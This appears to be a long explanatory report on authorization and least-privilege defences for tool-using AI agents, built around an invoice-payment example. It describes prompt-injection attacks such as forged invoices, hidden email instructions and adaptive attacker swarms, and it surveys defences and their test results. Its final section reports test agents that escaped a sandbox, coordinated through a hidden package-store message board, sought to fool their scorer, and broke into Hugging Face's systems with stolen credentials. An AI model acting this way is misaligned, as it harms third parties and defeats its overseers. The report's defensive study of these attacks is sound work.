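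Some researchers want to take a permission's details from the user's own words. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that an OAuth scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, even when the user's task implies a particular transfer to a particular person. Its system, PAuth, uses the task to determine which calls to permit. In its developers' own tests, PAuth let through every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, both in a separate deployment and on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks in which some of the material contains injected instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* objects that tasks can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. The invoice agent has a more basic problem. PAuth could derive permissions from "Pay the paper supplier 1,840 euros," but Ana tells the agent only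 to handle the day's invoices, without naming a supplier or an amount.

### Access that arrives late and leaves early

Just-in-time access limits how long an agent holds a permission. The invoice agent could start the day with read-only access. Once it had matched a bill to an order, its program would request the payment token, use it, and let it expire after five minutes. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that a client start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them.

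When a permission expires matters as much as when it is granted. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at each moment from least privilege over the whole life of a grant. An agent might make only permitted calls all day and still hold a payment token that it received at 9:00 and has not needed since 9:05. A token limited to five minutes or one use would prevent this.

Just-in-time access does little against a malicious invoice. The agent needs its payment permission immediately after reading the supplier's message, which is also when an injected instruction would take effect.

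### Checking every call outside the model

A company could write "never pay an account that is not in the register" into the agent's instructions. The model would read that rule alongside a supplier's message, and might follow the message instead. A check written in ordinary code and placed between the model and its tools returns the same result for the same call, whatever the model has read.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited the widely used agent frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, along with the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none authorizes each call with its actual values before running it unless the developer adds this check. A developer who gives an invoice agent a payment tool without adding the check therefore allows every payment that the tool's own credential allows.

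The check also has to be the only route to the payment system. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) connected an external gateway to two agent programs but left on their built-in tools for running commands, opening files and fetching web pages. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep the credentials in the gateway, which uses them only after approving a call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no credentials to log in with.

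### Two tests of hand-written rules

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. An example passport allows payments of up to 5,000 dollars each and 25,000 dollars a day. Before a tool runs, a policy engine checks the call against the passport and human-written rules for that kind of action. If the engine is unavailable, the call fails.

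Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the system and ran the test. In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. At the easiest level, which had permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts at the hardest level did. In several sessions, participants persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the model requested it, but the engine blocked it.

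The zero is less impressive than it looks because the rules at the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so no transfer, honest or fraudulent, could have gone through. The contest also included no legitimate payments that the rules might have blocked by mistake. Participants chose their own level, so the two groups may have differed. The contest is good evidence that an engine can enforce its rules even after an attacker has manipulated the model, but it doesn't show whether those rules can stop fraud while still letting the agent pay suppliers. The median check took 53 milliseconds on APort's cloud service, excluding time on the customer's network.

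Kodathala, who works at SportsVision AI, measured lost work in a test of his own gateway. He used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with 20 pairs per condition, each combining a legitimate task with an injected instruction. His main rule allowed payments only to payees on a list. The models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. The models still made seven calls between them that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes, and the gateway blocked all seven. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered both models' completion rate on tasks with no attack from 100% to 80%. Since one payment lowered the rate by 20 points, the rate was probably measured on about five tasks, so 80% is a very rough figure. Checking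 the rules added at most 0.03 milliseconds, apparently excluding the network trip to a gateway on another machine. Kodathala concedes that the gateway was a net loss for a model that already resisted the attacks, and that any fixed rule with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

Blocking the invoice agent's first payment to a new supplier is often right, because that is when fraud is most likely. Ana can check the supplier and add it to the register, though this causes some delay each time the company starts buying from a new one.

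### Letting a model write the rules

People can't write a separate policy for every task, so some systems have a language model do it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the policy and ordinary code to enforce it. A policy is a list of rules about tool names and their inputs, and any call that matches no rule fails.

1. A model reads Ana's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a policy that allows only a mailbox search for messages from that supplier.
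2. The search returns the bill, which gives an order number. The model proposes a new policy that also allows the agent to look up that order and queue a payment.
3. A program called an SMT solver, which can determine whether a set of logical conditions is ever satisfiable, looks for any call that the new policy allows and the old one forbade. It finds some, so the change is an expansion and needs approval.
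4. The order shows 1,840 euros. The model proposes limiting the payment to that supplier and that amount. The solver finds no newly allowed call, so the change takes effect automatically.
5. Another message contains an injected instruction to pay a different account. If the policy-writing model falls for it and proposes a rule to allow the payment, the solver classes the change as an expansion and holds it for approval.

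Under Progent, the set of calls available to the agent can only shrink between approvals. This guarantee holds even if the model fails to recognise an attack. After each tool call, a model has to decide whether the policy needs an update, so Progent adds model calls as well as checks.

Shi and colleagues tested their own system, Progent, in a setup where GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

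In these main tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's classification stopped nothing. The low attack rates therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote policies rather than the strength of the guarantee. A policy written once from the user's request and never changed reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

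### Separate permissions for each helper

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, start from a weakness in any policy that covers a whole task. If one helper agent reads untrusted material and another makes changes, a shared policy must allow both actions, so the helper that reads an injected instruction also has the authority to carry it out.

CapScope limits the permissions of agents that repair software. Before any agent opens a file, a model uses the developer's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and sets it as a fixed limit. When the coordinating agent hands a job to a helper, it proposes permissions for that helper, and the code discards any that exceed the limit. For example, a helper that runs the tests might be able to read files and run one test command,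 while only the helper that fixes the bug can change the source code.

The researchers, at Peking University, tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They put an injected instruction in one of five places, such as a comment or the output of a test, and ran each combination three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 300 runs. All runs used one model, Qwen3.5-Flash.

| Arrangement | Runs in which the injected action took place | Repairs completed | Mean time |
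|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of dangerous actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the injected actions, such as writing to a file in the project, looked like normal work. CapScope did better than the shared policy without losing any more repairs, but it took much longer. Some of the extra time came from agents repeatedly retrying a blocked action. The mean time also includes five runs that reached the 15-minute limit, and the median was 208 seconds.

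In two of CapScope's seven failures, the model that predicted the permissions left out the right to change the source code, which made the repair impossible. All three successful attacks came through an agent instruction file that loads automatically from the project. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a job, and therefore which permissions the helper gets, up to the ceiling. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the test used five small tasks and one model, but the difference between 33 and 3 is too large to attribute to chance.

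The invoice agent could be divided the same way, into one agent that reads the mailbox without access to payments and another that queues payments without seeing any emails. The first would still have to tell the second which invoice to pay, and an attacker's message could influence what it passes on. Defences that track where data came from address that problem.

### The limits of both kinds of rule

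A hand-written rule stays the same until somebody edits it. This helps during an attack, but someone has to update the rule when the company's suppliers change, and Uchibeke lists the need for manual updates among the limits of his system. People also make mistakes when they write rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent, which accepts both hand-written and generated policies, on the same grounds, because its guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete.

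The same work warns that when Progent updates a policy from a tool's results, malicious text in those results may loosen the policy. Progent therefore requires approval for any expansion of permissions, which works only if the approver examines each request. CapScope avoids this risk by fixing the maximum permissions before it reads anything untrusted, but a wrong prediction at the start can then make the task impossible. The invoice agent would often have this problem, because its next step depends on information in the emails.

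A workable compromise is for people to set the outer limits and let a model choose narrower ones inside them. Progent supports this by applying fixed rules first, so a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever the model writes later. Noyan's proposal also sets a ceiling for each role, narrows it for each task, and adds rules against dangerous combinations. For example, the company could forbid any single session to both edit a supplier's record and pay that supplier. If the model writes a poor policy for one invoice, the worst result is a payment that the company's rules allow, or a bill that waits for Ana.

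A company can judge how narrow to make an agent's permissions only if it also measures the inconvenience the restrictions cause. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of least privilege should count wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and the added delay, as well as the attacks stopped. Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure all of these.

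### Asking Ana each time

The most obvious safeguard is for a person to approve every action. Suppose the invoice agent handles forty bills a day with three tool calls each. Ana would receive 120 requests a day, which would take her forty minutes at twenty seconds each. Nearly all would be harmless, so she would probably start approving them without reading, a problem known as consent fatigue. Besides wasting her time, this could let a fraudulent payment through with a person's approval recorded in the log.

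Systems can ask for approval less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If each of the invoice agent's 120 calls led to an update and the same share held, Ana would get about seven requests a day. She could well get more, because "handle the invoices" is a less clear goal than many AgentDojo tasks state at the outset. Zhou and Zhang describe two other approaches. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Prudentia gives the agent the policies while it is planning, so it can choose steps that need no approval. Ana could also approve a whole plan at once.

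None of the four tests measured how ordinary users respond to repeated requests. Bouras and colleagues switched approval off. Uchibeke's design can refer a call to a person, but his software did not yet implement this. Progent's result of zero successful attacks relied on a reviewer who was checking policies for inappropriate rules, and who was therefore more attentive than Ana is on the last afternoon of the month. The best substitute is Progent's setting that approves everything, as a user with complete consent fatigue would. Its attack rate of 1.0% is reassuring, provided that the policy-writing model isn't also fooled. Shi and colleagues list users' mistaken approvals among the risks that their system reduces but cannot eliminate.

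For the invoice agent, it makes sense to require human approval only for payments that are both rare and risky, such as the first payment to a new supplier or a payment soon after a supplier's bank details change. The payment service should issue the approval request, as in the Transaction Authorization Challenge, and show the old and new account numbers side by side. The approver might see two or three requests a week, few enough to phone the supplier about each one.

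### What the tightest workable policy still allows

Suppose the company adopts all of this. The payment service accepts a request from the invoice agent only under these conditions:

- The supplier is in the register, and the service takes the bank account from there.
- The supplier and amount match an open purchase order, which the service then closes.
- The payment is at most 5,000 euros and keeps the agent under a daily total.
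- The token names this one payment and expires after five minutes.
- Ana has confirmed any change to the supplier's bank details.

An outsider who emails a new account number receives no payment. The agent also cannot pay the same order twice or split a large payment into small ones. Uchibeke notes that splitting payments can defeat checks that treat each call separately.

The policy still leaves the agent some choices. An injected instruction could lead it to pay one approved supplier early and leave another unpaid until a late fee falls due. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks of this kind, which stay within the permissions the task needs. A dishonest supplier with a genuine order could also bill for paper it never delivered. If the payment service is not set up to check deliveries, the payment meets every condition.

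The agent can also pay the wrong supplier without an attacker. Suppose the company buys from Northfield Paper and Northfield Packaging, both in the register and both with an open order for 1,840 euros. Northfield Paper sends a bill with no order number, and the agent matches it to the packaging order. The request to the payment service names Northfield Packaging, its order and the correct amount for that order. These details all agree, but the money goes to the wrong company. Kodathala says his own gateway likewise allows any call to a permitted tool with permitted inputs.

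To catch the error, the payment service would have to read the bill and work out which order it belonged to. If every bill came with a correct order number, a simple program could match them and the company wouldn't need an agent. Ana uses an agent because some bills arrive without a number, and for those the policy has to let the agent choose the matching order.

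## Why can a correctly authenticated agent still be turned against its owner?

A program can do harm with authority it holds legitimately. The classic example involves a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, calls his account a "nearly true story" in which he changed only inessential details.

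Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and to let it save them, Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records and Tymshare lost the billing information.

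Hardy argues that no simple check inside the compiler would have fixed this. The compiler could not refuse every file in that directory, because a customer might have legitimate access to one of them, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added another. He traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources.

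Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer could not give it one for the billing file without already having that capability. The term "confused deputy" now covers any program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves.

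### One email to the invoice agent

Suppose the company has given the invoice agent an SVID and a delegated token, and the payment service enforces Ana's limit of 5,000 euros, but the company has not yet restricted payments to the accounts in its supplier register. An impostor who has seen one of the paper supplier's old invoices sends a forged one for 1,840 euros. Below the total, the impostor has written that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment must go to the new account. The model follows this instruction, and the agent's program sends the request to the payment service.

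| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SVID | Pass | The caller is the registered process and holds the right private key |
| Token signature and expiry | Pass | The company's login service issued the token two minutes ago |
| Subject and actor | Pass | Ana did authorize this agent to act for her |
| Audience and scope | Pass | The token is for the payment service and includes `payments.queue` |
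| Proof of possession | Pass | The agent's own program signed the request |
| Amount | Pass | 1,840 euros is below the limit |

All of these results are correct. Nobody stole a key, forged a token or exceeded a limit, and the payment log correctly lists Ana and the invoice agent. Otsuka and colleagues similarly write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to make it act with the authority of whoever is asking. Podala Narasimha recommends a delegated token, with each tool allowing only what both the user and the agent may do. This works when a colleague with fewer rights than Ana asks the agent to pay a bill, because the agent is then limited to the colleague's permissions. It doesn't stop the forged invoice, because the agent is working for Ana, who is allowed to queue the payment. The impostor has no account at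 the company and makes no request of his own that a service could refuse.

### The inputs of an access decision

More checks of the same kind would not help, and the reason lies in what an access decision takes as its inputs. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a standard way for a service to ask a policy engine for a decision. The request contains a subject (the principal), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context, such as the time of day or the caller's location. The answer is true or false. Cedar, an open policy language, uses the same four inputs. It denies every request unless some rule permits it, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any that permit it. In both systems, the decision is a function:

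```
decision = f(principal, action, resource, context)
```

Here `f` stands for the company's current rules and stored facts, including any running totals. Because `f` is a function, two requests with the same four inputs must get the same answer, whatever caused them.

Ana might decide to settle the packaging supplier's open order early and tell the invoice agent to do so. At 8:20 the agent, acting for Ana, asks the payment service to queue 1,840 euros to the approved supplier against that order. The agent could send an identical request because a message planted in the mailbox told it to settle the order, though the supplier had delivered nothing. The company would want to allow the first request and stop the second, but the payment service cannot do both if these details are all it receives.

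Rules can still stop some attacks. A rule that payments go only to bank accounts in the supplier register stops an impostor who supplies a new account, because the account is part of the request. But no rule can distinguish two requests that are identical in everything it checks. Stronger authentication can't distinguish them either, because it only makes the service more certain of the principal, which was correct in both cases.

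One way around the argument is to include the cause, or some trace of it, among the inputs. The standards allow this. Gazitt and colleagues let the context contain any attributes, so it could include a field recording that the order number came from an email. But if the language model fills in that field, the planted message can include instructions for what to write. A reliable value has to come from ordinary code that tracks the data from the mailbox to the payment request.

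Details of a limit can also be lost when it passes from one system to another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a company's policy lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice, but the credential records only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and delivers the wrong document to Bob. A credential that specified the document and recipient would solve this problem.

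### Three routes to an agent's authority

An outsider can use an agent's authority by planting instructions in something the agent reads, stealing its credentials, or supplying one of its tools. Identity measures are much more effective against some of these attacks than others.

EchoLeak, the best-known case of planted instructions, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions using a person's mail and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers.

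Copilot was properly signed in and read only what the employee could read, so a better credential would not have helped. Narrower reading rights would have reduced what could leak. Podala Narasimha reports a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison popularised and Meta turned into its "Agents Rule of Two". Serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powers, and the ability to communicate with outsiders or change something. Removing any one of these limits the damage. The invoice agent's job needs all three unless the company splits it among separate agents.

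The 2026 study *Agents of Chaos* covers a wider range of attacks. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to subvert agents that had email, chat, files and a command line in a live environment. They documented eleven cases, including agents that obeyed people who were not their owners and agents that disclosed sensitive data. Kodathala classifies seven of the eleven as failures of identity or authorization, two as resource exhaustion, and two as outside the scope of authorization. He compared how three designs would handle the nine cases within scope. His own gateway blocked all nine, a tool-input policy in the style of the Open Agent Passport blocked four, and AIP-style delegation tokens blocked none.

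Kodathala's gateway did better because it requires a signature on every message from a user and ties each tool call to the latest signed message. A stranger gains nothing by writing "the owner has approved this" in a shared channel. Kodathala built the gateway and chose how to represent its rivals, so the exact scores deserve caution, but its advantage over a design that never identifies the speaker is plausible. He also notes that the signature alone does not constrain an injected instruction that takes effect under the current user's own authority. The forged invoice is such a case, because Ana started the work and her signature is valid.

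An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can bypass the model. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, a sales chatbot from Salesloft that connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers, who reported the campaign, found that the attackers also searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems. The attackers didn't need to trick the chatbot, because Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them.

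Identity measures would have helped most in this case. Proof of possession would have made the copied tokens useless on their own. Tokens that expire in minutes would have shortened the theft, and narrower scopes would have reduced the data the thief could reach. A thief with the same kind of token for the invoice agent could queue payments directly, without having to persuade the agent by email.

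An agent already cooperates with the tools it uses, including malicious ones. Kodathala, relying on a vendor's account, reports that *postmark-mcp*, a package that lets agents send email through the Model Context Protocol, had fifteen clean releases before a version that secretly sent the emails to an outsider. He also cites tampered copies of LiteLLM, a package that programs use to call language models, which were downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. Automated systems account for many such downloads, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. A tool can also mislead an agent before the tool runs, because the model reads each tool's description to decide when to use it. Podala Narasimha notes that researchers have planted instructions in these descriptions and in tool results.

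Zhou and Zhang describe ETDI, an identity measure in which a tool's provider signs each version of the tool's definition along with the permissions it requires. This would expose an impostor who published a tool under someone else's name. It would have helped less with *postmark-mcp*, where the harmful version followed fifteen clean ones in the same package, so the publisher's signature might have been valid. A company that accepted only the exact version it had reviewed, identified by a hash, would have stayed on a clean release until someone reviewed the new one.

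Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool that starts forwarding data creates a new disclosure even if its name and inputs stay the same. They suggest a written contract for each tool, listing the data it may send and to whom, so that the company can compare it with its policy. A dishonest provider could leave an effect out of the contract, so something outside the tool, such as a limit on the network addresses it can reach, would still have to enforce the contract.

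OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts the three routes in separate categories of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications: planted instructions under "Agent Goal Hijack", dishonest tools under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", and the misuse of credentials and inherited permissions under "Identity and Privilege Abuse". The last category also covers confused deputies, such as an agent that trusts another agent's request without checking whose authority is behind it. Otsuka and colleagues note that the list gives mitigation guidelines but defines no identity protocol. The categories overlap in practice. The forged invoice first hijacks the agent's goal and then abuses Ana's authority, and a company that dealt only with the identity category would still make the payment.

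### How often injection succeeds

The risk from planted instructions depends on how often models follow them. In the AgentDojo tests of Progent and Kodathala's gateway, GPT-4o often followed injected instructions when it had no defence, while two newer models never completed an attack. Both tests used fixed attacks, so this apparent progress may not hold against attacks that adapt. Fixed attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026). Researchers then let the attacker revise its text in response to the model's behaviour. In one such study, twelve published defences that had blocked almost every attack let more than 90% through.

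*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attacked AI agents by hand across 41 scenarios. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK and US government AI institutes and several AI developers. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

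Two smaller tests used newer models. *SIR* (2026) describes an automated attacker that improves its own methods and tests it on 50 tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted text in documents that a model had to use to write compliance paperwork.

| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, share of 271,588 attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest of 13 models) | 0.5% |
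| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 8.5% |
| *SIR*, share of data-theft cases | Claude 4.6 | 20% |
| | Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10% each |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, mean across types of attack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| | GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| | Three older open models | 83.8% to 89.7% |

The rows are not comparable, because the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' attempts, while *SIR* counted the cases in which its attacker eventually succeeded. The *SIR* figures for data theft probably represent one or two cases each. File deletion and tampering succeeded more often than data theft on all three models. The document test shows that the type of attack matters as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 5 never obeyed text that tried to override its instructions and leaked data in only 2% of trials, so other kinds of attack must account for most of its average. GPT-4o accepted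 falsified content in every trial.

Even a 0.5% success rate per attempt is a risk, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If attempts were independent, a hundred would give about a 39% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. The researchers call their results an upper bound because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker would rarely have. But the average also includes unskilled participants, so a skilled attacker could do better than the published rate.

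Models have since become better at resisting these attacks. Kurakin and colleagues write that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then investigated whether the problem was solved.

In each of the 100 scenarios, the agent has tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking, but the user's task needs only tools from the first. The attacker can add text to the last tool result, and wins if the agent calls one particular tool from the other field with almost exactly the specified inputs. The attacker consists of several teams of AI agents that try out texts, receive a score for each, share notes and look at one another's best attempts.

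The group succeeded reliably even against models that had seemed robust in the competition. It did better when a more capable model ran it, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash were especially bad at resisting it. The four Gemini versions ran without the protections that Google places around the model, so the results describe the models, not Google's products. The injected actions were harmless because the test measured whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, not whether it recognises a crime. A model might refuse to steal passwords but still log a stranger's blood pressure when told to.

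A fraudulent request to pay a supplier looks like the invoice agent's normal, harmless work, so a model's ability to recognise a crime would help little. A fraudster who guessed which model the company used could make the many scored attempts on it privately before sending any emails.

### Making the decision depend on where data came from

The best reply to the argument from inputs is to track where each piece of data came from and use that in the access decision. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk modelled the problem in a small programming language. They proved that capabilities, Hardy's solution, stop some confused-deputy attacks but not all, while ordinary access control stops none. In the attacks that capabilities miss, the attacker supplies no reference but influences which of the deputy's own references it uses.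 An agent that picks one of the company's open orders after reading an email is in a similar position. The researchers also proved that tracking the origin of values can prevent these attacks.

Their proofs concern programs whose steps someone can analyse. A language model combines all its input, so once that includes an untrusted email, any later output might reflect the email. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system from 2025, avoids this by dividing the work between two models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out a plan step by step. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the design. If Ana asked CaMeL to pay the paper supplier's latest bill, it would work as follows.

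1. The planning model reads Ana's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the supplier's latest message, extract the details, fetch the order and queue the payment.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels the message with its source, the supplier mailbox.
3. To extract the details, the interpreter passes the message to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns an order number, an amount and an account number, and the interpreter attaches the mailbox label to each.
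4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks a policy that takes the labels into account. If the policy requires the account number to come from the supplier register, an account number labelled as coming from the mailbox fails.

The impostor's line about a new bank reaches only the second model. It can change the account number that model returns, but it cannot add a step to the program. The policy can also use the number's label to check where it came from, so two requests that looked identical to the payment service now differ in their context.

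Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness vary. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and finds CaMeL much more secure than simpler defences such as marking untrusted text or filtering the available tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran the system and found a worse trade-off. With the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the model was MiMo-v2.5. Dividing the work between two models therefore gives little protection against that category unless the policy also uses the labels.

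The differences may come from the choice of model and the strictness of the policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the penalty will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL is also slow, because the programs it writes are longer than ordinary tool calls. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than lightweight defences.

Later systems keep the labels but apply them differently. ToolFence checks the source of sensitive inputs to each tool call and keeps calls within a budget. According to Zhou and Zhang, Fides labels data for both trustworthiness and confidentiality throughout the agent's loop, so a policy can also stop a salary list from reaching a supplier. Randori, the system in *The LLMbda Calculus*, is reportedly almost perfectly secure and as useful as an undefended agent. That would remove the main objection to CaMeL, but the result comes from Randori's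 own developers.

### What tracking cannot stop

Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an outside document. In one AgentDojo task, for example, a document directs a payment. CaMeL's developers counted this among only two successful attacks in their evaluation and placed it outside the threats the system is meant to handle. The other arose because the scoring counted quoting hotel reviews word for word as a successful attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently designed systems leave the same few cases unsolved, and concludes that these mark a limit of the whole approach rather than a weakness in any one design.

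This limit affects the invoice agent because paying an invoice means following instructions in an outsider's document. A policy that bars the agent from using any value from an email would block every payment, while one that allows all values would let the impostor's account number through.

The practical answer is to limit what each source can be used to decide. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its permissions from information that would widen them. If the user has approved sending a report to Alice, the agent may look up her address in a company directory, but following a document's instruction to copy in Bob would require a new permission. For invoices, the company could have the agent take the order number from the email, check the amount against the purchase order, and take the account only from the register. Security researchers call it endorsement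 when a policy deliberately lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

The argument from inputs also applies to endorsement. A fraudulent invoice from a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox has the same labels as an honest one, because labels record where data came from and both invoices came from the same mailbox. If both quote the same open order, the policy has to treat them alike. Telling them apart would require a fact from elsewhere, such as the warehouse's record of a delivery.

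Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads cause a different problem. CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before the email is opened, but the right steps for handling a bill without an order number depend on the bill's contents. The planner can work around this in ways that undo the protection. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* ran CaMeL on this task without policy checks, the planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, so an injected instruction took effect even though the planner never read it.

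Labels can also get lost between agents. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, an attacker plants an instruction in a database. The instruction reaches an email agent in a message from another agent, and the email agent's planner treats it as trusted and sends out private information. The multi-CaMeL design addresses this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The invoice agent and the currency agent could do the same inside the company, but an outside currency dealer would have to support the same channels. The delegated token that the company sends identifies Ana and the agents but not the source of any value in the request.

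Tracking offers little protection against a malicious tool. A policy can keep salary data from reaching an email tool, but the tool must receive the text of every message it sends. The interpreter can't detect whether it also sends a copy to the tool's author.

The interpreter has to be genuine, since a tampered one could label the impostor's account number as coming from the register. Workload identity helps with this, because an SVID with a strict selector, or a report from a secure enclave, can show the payment service that the caller is the interpreter the company reviewed. Since the interpreter is ordinary code, this evidence is also a good guide to what it will do.

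CaMeL treats the planning model's program as trustworthy because the model has read only Ana's request. If the planner wrote a harmful program in response to an honest request, the program's steps would show no outside influence, and only the policy's own limits could stop them.

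## What happens when the agent itself goes beyond its task?

An agent can also misuse its access even when nobody has tampered with what it reads. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person directing the attack.

Two detailed accounts appeared in August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own agents. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages they sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their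 report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught it making errors, so their counts are estimates.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given security flaw to break into a program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

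Many of the tasks seem to have had no solution. Of the 898, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave notes for other agents in an internal store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents used it as a message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most were looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer.

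The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that this was outside the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating, but the transcripts contradict this. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits the evidence better. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the credentials it had stolen.

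### Whose credentials the agents used

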